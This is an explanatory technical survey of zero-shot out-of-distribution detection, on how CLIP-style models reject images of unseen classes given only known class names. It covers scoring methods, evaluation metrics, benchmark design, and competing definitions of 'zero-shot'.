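# Zero-shot out-of-distribution detection: rejecting images of unseen classes using only the names of the known classes

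## Image classifiers, unseen classes and image-text models

In zero-shot out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a computer vision program is given the names of some known classes, such as twenty breeds of dog, but no example pictures of them. For each new picture, the program must either pick the right name or reject the picture because no name fits. Any class not on the list is an unseen class, and a picture that belongs to none of the known classes is an OOD image. Image-text models make this task possible because they learn from captioned pictures and can compare any image with any text.

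Researchers worked on rejection before such models existed, because an ordinary image classifier has no means of doing it.

### Why a classifier always picks from its list

An ordinary classifier learns from labelled images, meaning pictures that people have already sorted into classes. For a new picture it computes one number per class, called a logit, and a larger logit counts in favour of that class. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If zₖ is the logit of class k, its probability is

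pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over every class on the list. T is the temperature, a positive number that controls how strongly the probabilities favour the largest logit. Take three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5 the top class rises to 87%, and at T = 5 it drops to 40%.

A classifier's probabilities add up to 100% over its listed classes, whatever the picture shows. The list has no entry for "something else", so a picture of an unlisted class still gets one of the listed labels.

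A classifier trained on a checklist of species can only answer with a species on that checklist. This matters for ecologists, who now monitor moths with automatic cameras that use a lamp to attract the insects. To build a training dataset for such systems, Jain, Cunha and colleagues (2024), in *Insect Identification in the Wild*, worked with regional moth specialists to list the species that could occur in each of three regions. They then collected about 2.5 million images covering over 5,000 classes.

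Other species will still appear in front of the camera, and Chen, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Insect*, give three reasons. Most species have no scientific description yet (86% of those on land, by one estimate). Many described species lack data. Of the more than 2 million in the Catalogue of Life, only 65% have even one record in the main public database of sightings. A regional checklist also leaves out many well-documented species that fall outside its scope. The Central American part of their dataset has 636 known moth species, and they found 1,724 others in and around the region to represent the unexpected species a camera might photograph.

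*Resolving the identification of weak‐flying insects during flight* tests how a classifier for small flying insects handles a missing species by leaving one species at a time out of the training data. When trained without sycamore aphids, the classifier labelled 62.3% of them as English grain aphids and 20.9% as pollen beetles. Its probabilities were usually lower for the missing species, which a detector could use, but they stayed fairly high for two of the species.

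Paez Salamanca (2026) points out in *Is conservation AI ready?* that one such error, recording a threatened species as a common one, can make a site seem less valuable for conservation and distort later decisions about it.

### Scores and thresholds

Supervised OOD detection adds a rejection step to a classifier trained on labelled images. The detector gives higher scores to images that look more like the known classes and rejects any image that scores below a threshold. Most of the research has focused on the choice of score.

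The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability a classifier assigns to its top class. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". They also showed that MSP can be misleading as a measure of confidence. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average MSP was 91%. But a randomly chosen real digit still outscored a randomly chosen patch of noise about 90% of the time, so MSP was useful for ranking the images.

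*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) computes an energy score, T · log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T), from the logits before softmax, with the sign set so that higher means more likely known. It uses the logits because softmax depends only on the differences between them. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, so MSP is 67% in both cases, but the energy score is 12.4 for the first set and 2.4 for the second. The paper gives a real example from a classifier of everyday objects, in which a picture of a known class and a photograph of a house number had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

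The Mahalanobis score, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), is the negative distance between the nearest class average and the feature vector that the network computes for an image. The distance accounts for how much the features normally vary. Computing the class averages requires labelled images of every known class, so a zero-shot user cannot compute the score in this form.

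Thresholds usually depend on known-class images too. Liu and colleagues set theirs so that a large fraction of such images pass.

### AUROC and FPR95

A detector that rejects every image lets no OOD image through but is useless, and real models can fail this way in practice. In *TerraIncognita*, Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues (2025) showed insect photographs to twelve multimodal models, which take a picture and a question and reply in text, and told them to answer "Unknown" when unsure. Claude 3 Opus withheld a species name on 88% of the images of rare, probably unfamiliar species, but it also offered no species name for any of the well-documented ones. GPT-4.1 offered one for 61% of the well-documented species but withheld one for only 55% of the rare ones.

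A fair measure must therefore include both known-class and OOD images, and the field mostly uses two. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random known-class image scores higher than a random OOD image. It requires no threshold, and ranges from 50% for chance to 100% for perfect separation. FPR95 (false positive rate at 95% true positive rate) is the share of OOD images the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known-class images. A lower FPR95 is better.

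Suppose a test has 20 known-class images and 10 OOD images, with these scores:

| Score | Known-class images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 16 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

There are 20 × 10 = 200 ways to pair a known-class image with an OOD image. The sixteen known-class images at 0.9 score higher than all ten OOD images (160 pairs), the three at 0.5 score higher than eight (24 pairs), and the one at 0.2 scores higher than none, so AUROC is 184/200, or 92%. A threshold of 0.5 accepts 19 of the 20 known-class images (95%) and two of the ten OOD images, so FPR95 is 20%.

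If the three known-class images with scores of 0.5 scored 0.25 instead, AUROC would fall to 80%. FPR95 would jump to 100%, because the threshold would have to drop to 0.25 to keep 95% of the known-class images, and every OOD image scores above that. FPR95 is very sensitive to the lowest-scoring known-class images, much more so than AUROC.

With real data, too, a detector can have a respectable AUROC and still accept many OOD images. *RankOOD* (2025) lists MSP results for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten everyday classes. Against OOD images of similar subjects, AUROC was 88% and FPR95 was 48%, so the detector would accept nearly half of the OOD images at the FPR95 threshold. Which method is better can also depend on the measure. When Liu and colleagues replaced MSP with energy on CIFAR-10, average FPR95 over six sets of OOD images fell from 51% to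 33%, while AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On photographs of textures, energy had the better FPR95 but MSP had the better AUROC.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD

Results also depend heavily on which unseen classes a test uses. Near-OOD classes closely resemble known ones, as wolves do when "dog" is on the list, while far-OOD classes, such as woven cloth, do not. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) takes this distinction from Winkens and colleagues and illustrates it with a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes. House numbers are far-OOD for this classifier, and existing methods reached an AUROC close to 99% on them. CIFAR-10 images are near-OOD, and the best earlier result was around 85%. Fort and colleagues raised that to 96% with a larger network first trained on a much bigger image collection.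 They also tried a version of the task by hand and got about 96%.

There is no agreed line between near-OOD and far-OOD images. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) describes near-OOD images as "semantically or visually closer" to the known classes, but an image can be close in one of these ways and not the other. The widely used OpenOOD benchmark labels whole datasets as near or far, so a label may not fit every image in a dataset. The distinction still matters when reading the literature, because most of the OOD datasets in earlier papers were far-OOD, which is easier to detect, as *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) notes.

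Chen and colleagues run a finer-grained test with moths. They test detectors on moths from the known species' region and its surroundings, on moths from Australia, and on insects and spiders other than moths. The local moths include far more species that share a genus with a known species than the other groups do. According to *CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an unknown species can lie close to the boundary of one particular known species and cause confident errors there. Their method, which also trains on images of additional species, reaches a mean AUROC of 98.4% on the Central American data. Detectors can therefore separate even very similar species when there are enough labelled images to learn from, but a zero-shot user has none.

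### CLIP and classification by name

Most zero-shot detectors start from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which was developed at OpenAI and introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). CLIP has two neural networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector and a text encoder that turns text into a vector with the same number of dimensions. CLIP measures how well a picture and a text match by the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

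Radford and colleagues collected 400 million images from the internet, together with the text that accompanied them, and trained on them in batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. The images and texts in a batch can be combined in about a billion ways, of which only 32,768 are real pairs. The training procedure, called contrastive training, adjusted both encoders to raise the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lower it for all the others. The task was to match each image to its own text from the whole batch, and each text to its own image. A softmax turned the similarities into probabilities. Its temperature was learned, which in practice means that each cosine was multiplied by a learned number, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100.

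The finished model can classify pictures without further training:

1. Put each class name into a prompt such as "A photo of a dog."
2. Run the prompts through the text encoder to get one vector per class.
3. Run the picture through the image encoder.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the picture and each class, scale by the temperature, and apply softmax.
5. Answer with the class that has the highest probability, which is the class whose text vector is closest to the picture.

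Radford and colleagues call this zero-shot classification because it uses no labelled images of the classes. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, their best model classified 76.2% of images correctly, matching a well-known earlier network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet images.

The wording of the prompt affects CLIP's accuracy. A bare class name can be ambiguous ("boxer" is a dog breed and an athlete), and internet captions are rarely a single word. Using "A photo of a …" instead of the bare name raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 different prompts raised it by another 3.5. Accuracy also varies a lot by subject. On a dataset of flower species, CLIP did worse than a classifier trained on one labelled picture per class, so it may also do poorly on other obscure subjects, such as a little-known group of moths.

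A user can change CLIP's classes by typing different names, but the softmax still runs only over those names, so CLIP also has no output for "none of these". Its training did not require one, because every image in a batch had its own text in the same batch.

Suppose the list is "dog", "cat" and "horse", the multiplier is 100, and a photograph of a wolf has cosine similarities of 0.26, 0.22 and 0.21 with the three prompts. CLIP gives "dog" a probability of 98%. A photograph of woven cloth with similarities of 0.16, 0.12 and 0.11 matches every name much less well, but the gaps between the similarities are the same, so "dog" gets 98% again. Softmax discards the low level of all three similarities, which was the only sign that nothing on the list fits the cloth.

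### Open-set recognition

Some work on this problem is called open-set recognition, in which a classifier must also label known classes correctly and detect unseen ones. It differed from OOD detection mainly in how researchers built their tests. For open-set recognition, they usually divided the classes of a single dataset into known and unseen. *OpenOOD* (2022) includes a test that uses six of the ten handwritten digits as known classes and the other four as unseen. For OOD detection, they usually treated one whole dataset as known and different datasets as OOD, which tends to produce far-OOD tests.

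Methods carry over between open-set recognition and OOD detection. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) tested leading methods in both settings and found a strong correlation between their performance on the two. In work on image-text models, the two fields have largely merged. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the leading conferences and journals up to June 2024 and found no papers on open-set recognition with such models. Papers on OOD detection had taken over its practice of splitting one dataset into known and unknown classes. Supervised work, including the moth studies above, still uses the term "open-set recognition".

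Miyai and colleagues also say that the meaning of "out-of-distribution" (OOD) has changed. It used to mean different from the training data, but that definition is little help with CLIP because its training data covers an enormous range of subjects. With CLIP, an image is OOD if it belongs to none of the classes the user named, even if the model was trained on thousands of similar images.

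## What the task gives and what it asks

A zero-shot detector starts from a user's list of class names, Y = {y₁, …, y_K}, where K is the number of known classes. A pretrained model contributes an image encoder I and a text encoder T. For each test image x, the detector returns either one of the K names or the answer "out":

f(x; Y, I, T) ∈ Y ∪ {out}

The user supplies only the names of the known classes, with no labelled images of those classes and no description of what the OOD images might show.

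Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP*, stated the task in words, as the two duties of classifying known-class images and rejecting the rest. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, kept both duties and wrote the rejection step as a function G(x; Y, T, I) with the values "in" and "out". Their detector works as follows:

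1. For each name yᵢ, compute sᵢ(x), the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the vector of a prompt containing that name.
2. Combine these similarities into one score, S(x).
3. If S(x) is below a threshold λ, answer "out".
4. Otherwise, answer with the name that has the highest similarity.

Ming and colleagues choose the threshold λ so that a large share of known-class images, such as 95%, score above it. The task's inputs don't include those images, so a user with only the class names must choose λ another way.

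A detector can make three kinds of mistake: accepting an OOD image, rejecting a known-class image, or accepting a known-class image under the wrong name. AUROC and FPR95 don't measure the third, so labeling every husky "beagle" doesn't worsen a detector's score on either.

A change that improves classification can make rejection worse. Ming and colleagues trained a single extra layer on CLIP's image vectors using labelled ImageNet images, which raised classification accuracy from 73% to 84%. But when they used the trained classifier's MSP to reject images, average FPR95 over four OOD datasets was 54%, compared with 38% for their zero-shot score. With the energy score, the same classifier's average was 29%, so the labelled images helped with rejection, but only with a suitable score.

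Some later papers define the task as rejection alone. Ansari, Wang and Xiong (2025), in *NegRefine*, ask only whether an image belongs to any class on the list. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *OT-DETECTOR*, also define a function with two outputs that takes one image at a time. However, their method scores a whole test set together, so an image's score depends on the other images in the set, which f does not take as input.

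### The class list determines what is OOD

Ming and colleagues define OOD by the user's class list, regardless of the pretraining data. An image of a wolf is OOD if the list has no name for it, even if CLIP can recognise it. Miyai and colleagues note that an older definition depended on whether the model could recognise the image.

Suppose CLIP gives a photograph of a wolf these similarities:

| Name | Similarity to the photograph |
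|---|---|
| wolf | 0.31 |
| dog | 0.26 |
| fox | 0.25 |
| cat | 0.22 |
| horse | 0.21 |
| bear | 0.20 |

Whether an image is out-of-distribution depends on the user's list of class names. Suppose a vet lists "dog", "cat" and "horse", a forest ranger lists "wolf", "fox" and "bear", and both submit the same photograph of a wolf. The detector scores the photograph by its highest similarity to any name on the list, and rejects it if the score is below 0.28. With the vet's list the score is 0.26, so the detector answers "out". With the ranger's list it is 0.31, so the detector answers "wolf". Both answers are correct, because only the lists differ. If a third user's list included "mammal", the photograph would belong to a known class and "out" would be a mistake.

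The user never names the OOD classes, so they are everything that is not on the list. A benchmark has a fixed set of them, which Fort and colleagues number K + 1 to K + O. In practice, a user does not know O or whether the set is finite.

Researchers have swapped known and OOD classes in real tests too. Fort and colleagues gave CLIP only the names of the known classes and tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. AUROC was 89% with the ten CIFAR-10 names and 69% with the hundred CIFAR-100 names. A longer list gives an OOD image more chances to resemble something on it, which may explain part of the gap. Ming and colleagues swapped two small sets of ImageNet classes chosen to resemble each other, with pairs such as dog and wolf. AUROC was above 98% in both directions, but FPR95 was 5% with one list and 13% with the other. A measure of CLIP's OOD detection therefore means little without the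 list of names and the images it has to reject.

### Supervised, few-shot and zero-shot detection

Few-shot detection lies between supervised and zero-shot detection. It uses a handful of labelled images per known class, usually between 1 and 16 in experiments, according to Miyai and colleagues. They count a method as few-shot even if it only keeps those images for reference and never trains on them.

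| | Supervised | Few-shot | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images needed | Usually a full training set covering every known class | Usually 1 to 16 per known class | None |
| Work when the class list changes | Collect images of the new classes and retrain or fine-tune | Collect a few images and repeat the tuning, or update the reference images | Encode the new names |
| What defines a class | Its training images | Its name together with a few images | Its name, as the text encoder represents it |
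| Class means | Can be estimated | Can be estimated roughly | Cannot be estimated; text vectors take their place |
| Covariance | Can be estimated with enough images | Often cannot be estimated reliably | Cannot be estimated |
| Threshold | Can be set on held-out known-class images | Can be set roughly, if some images are held out | Cannot be set on known-class images |

The covariance row matters for methods such as the Mahalanobis score, which accounts for how features vary by using the inverse of their covariance matrix. A common version of CLIP produces 512-dimensional vectors. With 20 classes and 16 images of each, there are 320 vectors, and subtracting the class averages leaves variation in at most 300 independent directions. The matrix has no inverse unless the vectors vary in all 512. With one image per class, each class average is that image's vector, so the measured variation is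 zero.

Even with plenty of images, these estimates do not always detect OOD images better than class names do. On ImageNet, Ming and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis score, computed from CLIP's image vectors, with their own score, which uses text vectors instead of class averages. Averaged over four OOD datasets, AUROC was 73% for the Mahalanobis score and 91% for the text-based score. They note that the inverse covariance can be inaccurate when there are many classes and few samples.

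Radford and colleagues compared CLIP, classifying images from class names alone, with simple classifiers trained on CLIP's vectors for labelled images. Averaged over 20 datasets, CLIP using names was as accurate as a classifier trained on four images per class. The number of images needed to match it ranged from less than one per class on some datasets to an estimated 184 on another. These figures measure ordinary classification rather than rejection, but they suggest that going without labelled images does little harm for some class lists and a lot for others.

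Zero-shot detection is attractive in practice because switching to a new list of known classes takes little work. Ming and colleagues used one unchanged CLIP model for lists of birds, cars, foods, pets and three selections of ImageNet classes. Average AUROC ranged from 94% to almost 100%, but most of the OOD images were easy to tell apart from the known classes. For example, some tests used images of textures as the OOD images for a list of car models.

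Some methods fall between these settings. In what Miyai and colleagues call open-vocabulary OOD detection, the developer tunes a detector on images from a small subset of the known classes, and the user then adds the remaining classes by name. "Few-shot" can also refer to images of OOD classes, as in the "few-shot outlier exposure" of Fort and colleagues. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as OOD, a single image per OOD class raised their supervised detector's AUROC from 96% to 98.7%.

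### Zero-shot learning and zero-shot anomaly detection

Zero-shot learning is an older task with a confusingly similar vocabulary. *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition* (2016) defines it with two sets of classes, S (seen) and U (unseen). The classifier learns from labelled images of the classes in S. It has no labelled images of the classes in U, but it does have a list of them. In the conventional version, every test image belongs to a class in U, while the generalised version also includes test images from classes in S.

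A zero-shot learner trained on horses and tigers might have to recognise a zebra, but the correct label for every test image, including "zebra", is on its list. In OOD detection, the list omits the unseen classes, so the correct answer for an image from one of them is "out". The two tasks also use "zero-shot" differently: zero-shot learning lacks labelled images only for the unseen classes, while zero-shot OOD detection lacks them for the known classes too.

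The two tasks also treat pretraining differently. In *Zero-Shot Learning*, Xian, Schiele and Akata (2017) call some published results flawed because the models were pretrained on classes that were supposed to be new. Ming and colleagues' definition of zero-shot out-of-distribution detection allows this overlap. Radford and colleagues had already used "zero-shot" more loosely when they introduced CLIP, to mean performance on a new dataset instead of on new classes.

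Zero-shot anomaly detection looks for defects in a known kind of object, usually in industrial inspection. *WinCLIP* (2023) describes a simple version in which CLIP compares a picture with two prompts, such as "normal circuit board" and "anomalous circuit board". If "circuit board" is a known class, an OOD detector should accept a picture of a cracked circuit board because the object still belongs to that class, but an anomaly detector should flag it. Unlike OOD detectors, anomaly detectors often have to locate the defect as well.

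In anomaly detection, the user can also describe the target in words, at least vaguely, because "anomalous" describes a state of an object the user has named. Miyai and colleagues report that using both "normal" and "anomalous" prompts worked better than using the "normal" prompt alone. Someone who wants to reject unseen classes has no equally obvious word to use as a prompt.

### What a name leaves undecided

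A class name often does not make clear which images belong to the class, although the definition so far relies on everyone knowing this.

Many words have more than one meaning. Suppose an ornithologist's list of known classes is "heron", "stork" and "crane", and the camera photographs a construction crane at the edge of a marsh. The ornithologist would want the answer "out", but the picture matches "a photo of a crane" well. Radford and colleagues point out that ImageNet has a class for each kind of crane. *ReCo* (2022) found that two labels, one of them "crane", each stood for two different ImageNet classes, and left out all four classes when testing how well CLIP could find images by name.

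Shared words are more common when you count every word attached to a class. *On zero-shot recognition of generic objects* (2019) reports that 38% of ImageNet classes share at least one word with another class. The paper's remedy is to keep only the class that matches a word's main meaning, but this doesn't help someone who needs a class that was removed.

A known-class image can also be wrongly rejected because it matches its own name poorly. This can happen when the name is ambiguous, since "Bombay" is both a cat breed and a city, and "bass" is both a fish and an instrument. *Leveraging Cross-Modal Neighbor Representation for Improved CLIP Classification* (2024) recommends "Bombay Cat" and "bass fish" instead. Radford and colleagues found that adding a category to the prompt, such as "a type of pet", helped on several specialised datasets.

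Rewording a class name helps only if someone knows which meaning is right. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) gives the example of "maillot", which appears in the names of two ImageNet classes. The dictionary defines one as tights for dancers or gymnasts and the other as a one-piece swimsuit. OpenAI's published code for CLIP contains a customised set of ImageNet names, so even the standard classification test does not use the original names unchanged.

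One class can also contain another. If the list includes "dog" but not "husky", a picture of a husky belongs to a known class. If it includes "husky" and "beagle" but not "dog", a poodle is OOD. If it includes both "dog" and "husky", a husky has two correct names, but the detector can return only one.

CLIP handles broad and narrow class names unevenly. *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* (2022) examined the quarter of ImageNet test images for which the right class was among CLIP's top five answers but not first. For example, CLIP misclassified most images of the class "balloon", and using the narrower name "hot-air balloon" often fixed the error. CLIP also tended to label images of the class "tusker" as "Asian elephant", whose name includes the word "elephant".

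Some detectors use negative labels, which are extra names that give OOD images something else to match. These labels can also cause a detector to reject an image of a known class. Ansari and colleagues show a picture from the ImageNet class "daisy" that an existing detector rejected because its similarity was 0.319 with "daisy" and 0.348 with the negative label "blue-eyed african daisy".

Sources disagree on whether African daisies count as daisies. Ansari and colleagues treat them as a subcategory, but WordNet, the database of word meanings that supplies ImageNet's class names, lists "daisy" and "african daisy" at the same level. Whether a picture of an African daisy is OOD when "daisy" is the only known class therefore depends on which source the user follows.

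Images with several objects cause a different difficulty, because the definition assumes that each image belongs to only one class. Ansari and colleagues give the example of a bee on a flower, from the ImageNet class "bee". The image's similarity was 0.302 with "bee" and 0.319 with the negative label "tickseed sunflower", and the detector rejected it, although both names fit the picture. Someone counting bees would want to accept it, while someone sorting photographs by their main subject might not. Even a single object can fit two descriptions. For example, the detector rejected a leaf-shaped necklace because it matched "pinnate-leaved item".

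Miyai and colleagues describe a version of the task, called full-spectrum OOD detection, in which a drawing of a dog belongs to the class "dog". Its tests include images of known classes in unusual styles or with added corruption, and the detector must accept them. This agrees with the formal definition, under which only the subject of the picture counts. But a user who counts animals from camera images would probably want to reject a cartoon dog on a passing van, and the word "dog" alone does not convey that.

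### What labelled images would settle

A few labelled pictures would resolve several of these cases. Ten pictures of birds labelled "crane" would rule out the construction machine. If the pictures labelled "dog" included huskies and poodles, both breeds would belong to the class. Pictures labelled "bee", each with a different flower, would show that the flower does not matter. Drawings among the pictures labelled "dog" would show that a drawing of a dog counts as a dog.

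Labelled images can also reveal that a name describes its class poorly. *Learning to Name Classes for Vision and Language Models* (2023) describes a method that adjusts class names to suit the images in a dataset. In a dataset of driving scenes, the method changed "tricycle" to "rickshaw", which better described the vehicles pictured. Another class in that dataset was named "misc.", which gives a text encoder almost no information about what the class looks like.

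But images leave some questions open that a name would settle. Radford and colleagues note that a picture usually contains many visual concepts, so a few examples could fit many different classes. Five photographs of huskies in snow could illustrate "husky", "dog", "sled dog" or "winter". If the labelled images are all photographs, that does not show that the user wants to reject drawings, either.

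Training on labelled images can even teach a classifier the wrong feature. Ming and colleagues tested this with a dataset of birds in which the type of bird tends to match the background, such as water. The OOD images had the same kinds of background but no birds, such as a boat on water. At the FPR95 threshold, a classifier trained on the labelled images accepted 40% of these OOD images, while the zero-shot detector accepted 6%. The Mahalanobis score, which also relied on labelled images, did best, at 2%. So the labelled images contained the information needed to tell the boats from the birds, but the trained classifier's MSP captured it poorly.

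### Who introduced zero-shot OOD detection

Three papers have a claim to the setting, and the answer depends on what counts as zero-shot.

Miyai and colleagues credit Fort and colleagues' 2021 work on zero-shot OOD detection. The Miyai definition of zero-shot prohibits only the use of images of the known classes. Fort and colleagues used none, but their proposed method gave CLIP the names of the OOD classes as well as the known ones. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as OOD, this raised AUROC from 69% to 95%. Crediting this work therefore implies that a zero-shot detector may receive the names of the classes it has to reject.

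Esmaeilpour and colleagues rejected that assumption as impractical. They described their work as the first to perform zero-shot OOD detection, because it needed neither labelled images of the known classes nor prior knowledge of the unseen ones. This implies a stricter definition, but one that still allows training, since their method trains a text generator on captioned images of everyday scenes. Their claim to be first is not entirely consistent with the rest of the paper, where they write that Fort and colleagues perform zero-shot OOD detection with CLIP, while noting that it was not the main focus of that work.

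Ming and colleagues claimed, more narrowly, to be the first to show that a single pretrained model could perform well on a wide variety of OOD detection tasks with no training and no information about OOD images. They also cited earlier work on zero-shot OOD detection for text. People who credit them with the setting probably mean its most restrictive form, in which the detector uses only the names of the known classes and an existing model.

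Both earlier papers had already included that form as a baseline. The 69% that Fort and colleagues improved on came from CLIP with only the known names. Esmaeilpour and colleagues also ran CLIP this way, with MSP as the score. It reached an average AUROC of 87% over five tests, compared with 91% for their own method, but they listed it among the baselines that they said required labelled data. Of the three groups, Fort and colleagues were the first to run a detector of the strictest kind, Esmaeilpour and colleagues the first to define zero-shot OOD detection as a task, and Ming and colleagues the first to make the strictest version their main subject.

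## Which assumptions about unseen classes are allowed

Most zero-shot detectors use some information beyond the user's list of names. *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to predict what else might appear. *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) trains a second text encoder on captioned images so that CLIP can respond to prompts such as "a photo without a dog". *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) keeps training its detector on the unlabelled images being classified. *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines zero-shot in a way that allows this, because it excludes only training samples and true labels from the target domain.

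It is easier to see what a method assumes if we ask whether a developer could have fixed the whole procedure before anyone knew which unseen classes would appear. This test is our own, not a standard from the literature.

Suppose a developer finishes a detector before someone else chooses the OOD images. The detector includes every prompt, word list, model and numerical setting, and the rules for anything it computes from a test image. If the developer would need to change any of these after learning which images were chosen, the method depends on knowledge that a user does not have.

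A zero-shot method must do without labelled images of the known classes, as well as satisfy the limits on information about the unseen classes. Those limits are not enough on their own, because a supervised detector trained on thousands of labelled dog images can satisfy them.

| Information | Could a developer fix it in advance? | Who allows it, and why |
|---|---|---|
| True names of the unseen classes | No | Fort and colleagues use them. Miyai and colleagues count this as zero-shot because it involves no known-class images, but call it infeasible in real applications. Esmaeilpour and colleagues reject it. |
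| OOD validation images | No, if they show the classes in the test | Esmaeilpour and colleagues describe tuning on them as common practice in OOD detection, but avoid it themselves. |
| A general dictionary | Yes | Ansari and colleagues and Miyai and colleagues, because choosing the words takes only text and no known-class images. |
| Labels guessed by a language model | Yes, if the prompt does not depend on the type of unseen class | Cao and colleagues, because the model needs only the known names. |
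| Captions of the test image | Yes, as a rule for producing them | Esmaeilpour and colleagues, because this takes no labelled known-class images and no prior knowledge of the unseen classes. |
| Auxiliary image-caption data | Yes | Wang and colleagues and Miyai and colleagues, because the user still supplies only names. The definition in Ansari and colleagues excludes it. |
| Generated or retrieved images of known classes | Yes | The developers of a method called LAPT, because it saves the user from collecting and labelling images. Miyai and colleagues count it as few-shot. |
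| Earlier test images | Yes, as a rule for updating the detector | *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, because the images have no labels. |

A detector does much better when given the true names of the unseen classes. Cao and colleagues tested their detector with these names for comparison, but noted that they are unavailable in practice. On the two lookalike sets of ImageNet classes described earlier, its average FPR95 was 0.2% with the true names and 9.1% with the language model's guesses. Ming and colleagues' detector, which uses only the known names, averaged 11.2%.

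Using a dictionary as a source of negative labels is allowed, but some tests make it look more useful than it would be in the field. ImageNet's class names come from WordNet, so when a benchmark splits ImageNet into known and unseen classes, a detector that draws its negative labels from WordNet has every unseen name in its pool of candidates, even if it does not select them all. In the field, an unseen class may not be in any dictionary, for example a moth species that nobody has described.

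Methods that train on generated or retrieved images are harder to classify as zero-shot or few-shot. They use pictures of the known classes, which is why Miyai and colleagues call LAPT few-shot, but the user still supplies only names. An ambiguous name such as "crane" doesn't specify whether the program should fetch pictures of the bird or the machine.

Learning from earlier test images also changes the task. Even if the developer fixes the update rule in advance, after a week the detector has processed many images of the unseen classes. It might accept a photograph on Monday and reject the same photograph on Friday, whereas the function f defined earlier always gives the same result for the same image.

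### Two readings of "zero-shot"

Researchers disagree mainly about what extra training to allow. Miyai and colleagues forbid training on known-class images but permit it on other data. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) similarly defines zero-shot detectors as needing no further training on known-class data. Ansari and colleagues define the zero-shot setting more strictly, with no training data for fine-tuning CLIP or adjusting its prompts. Yet they describe every method in their main results table as zero-shot, including CLIPN and the detector from Esmaeilpour and colleagues, which both train on captioned images.

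The looser reading fits what a user has to do, since someone who deploys CLIPN supplies only class names. Training takes a lot of computation, as Miyai and colleagues note, but it happens once, and the trained model then works across a wide range of subjects.

CLIP learned from captioned images, so it is hard to say why more training of a similar kind should change whether a method counts as zero-shot. If OpenAI had included negated captions in the original training, a detector like CLIPN might have needed no auxiliary training. Papers also start from different versions of CLIP. Wang and colleagues use models trained on the Laion-2B dataset, while Cao and colleagues use OpenAI's weights.

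The stricter reading makes comparisons more informative. If two methods use the same model and the same class names, any difference in their results comes from how they use them. If one method also trains on auxiliary data, the difference could also come from that data. In Ansari and colleagues' table, average FPR95 is 53% for Ming and colleagues' detector and 39% for CLIPN, but the table doesn't separate the effect of CLIPN's use of negation from that of its additional images. Cao and colleagues print CLIPN's results in grey to mark its use of auxiliary data, and call one comparison with it unfair.

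Auxiliary data can also suit some classes better than others. Esmaeilpour and colleagues trained their text generator on captions from the MS-COCO dataset. For a picture of an espresso, the generator produces words such as "coffee", which they attribute to the lack of finer-grained terms in those captions. Their detector can still work without the exact word, but different training captions would give it different candidates.

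Even the stricter reading allows a good deal of outside knowledge. Ansari and colleagues define the task with CLIP and the known class names as the only inputs, but their detector also takes words from WordNet and uses a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to remove unsuitable ones. If auxiliary captions are objectionable because they bring in knowledge of the wider world, the same objection applies to the language model.

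The looser reading also leaves "known-class images" undefined. CLIPN trains on a large collection of captioned photographs, which almost certainly includes dogs, so a ban on every picture of a known class would exclude it whenever "dog" was on the list. Miyai and colleagues' definition only works if "known-class images" means images that a person or program picked out as examples of the user's classes.

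The looser reading is usually enough for someone choosing a detector, because it describes what they would have to supply. A paper that compares ways of scoring images should separately report methods that use extra training, because that training confuses the comparison.

### Assumptions that every method makes

Even the strictest detector assumes that the unseen classes do not overlap the known ones, and that the image encoder can tell them apart.

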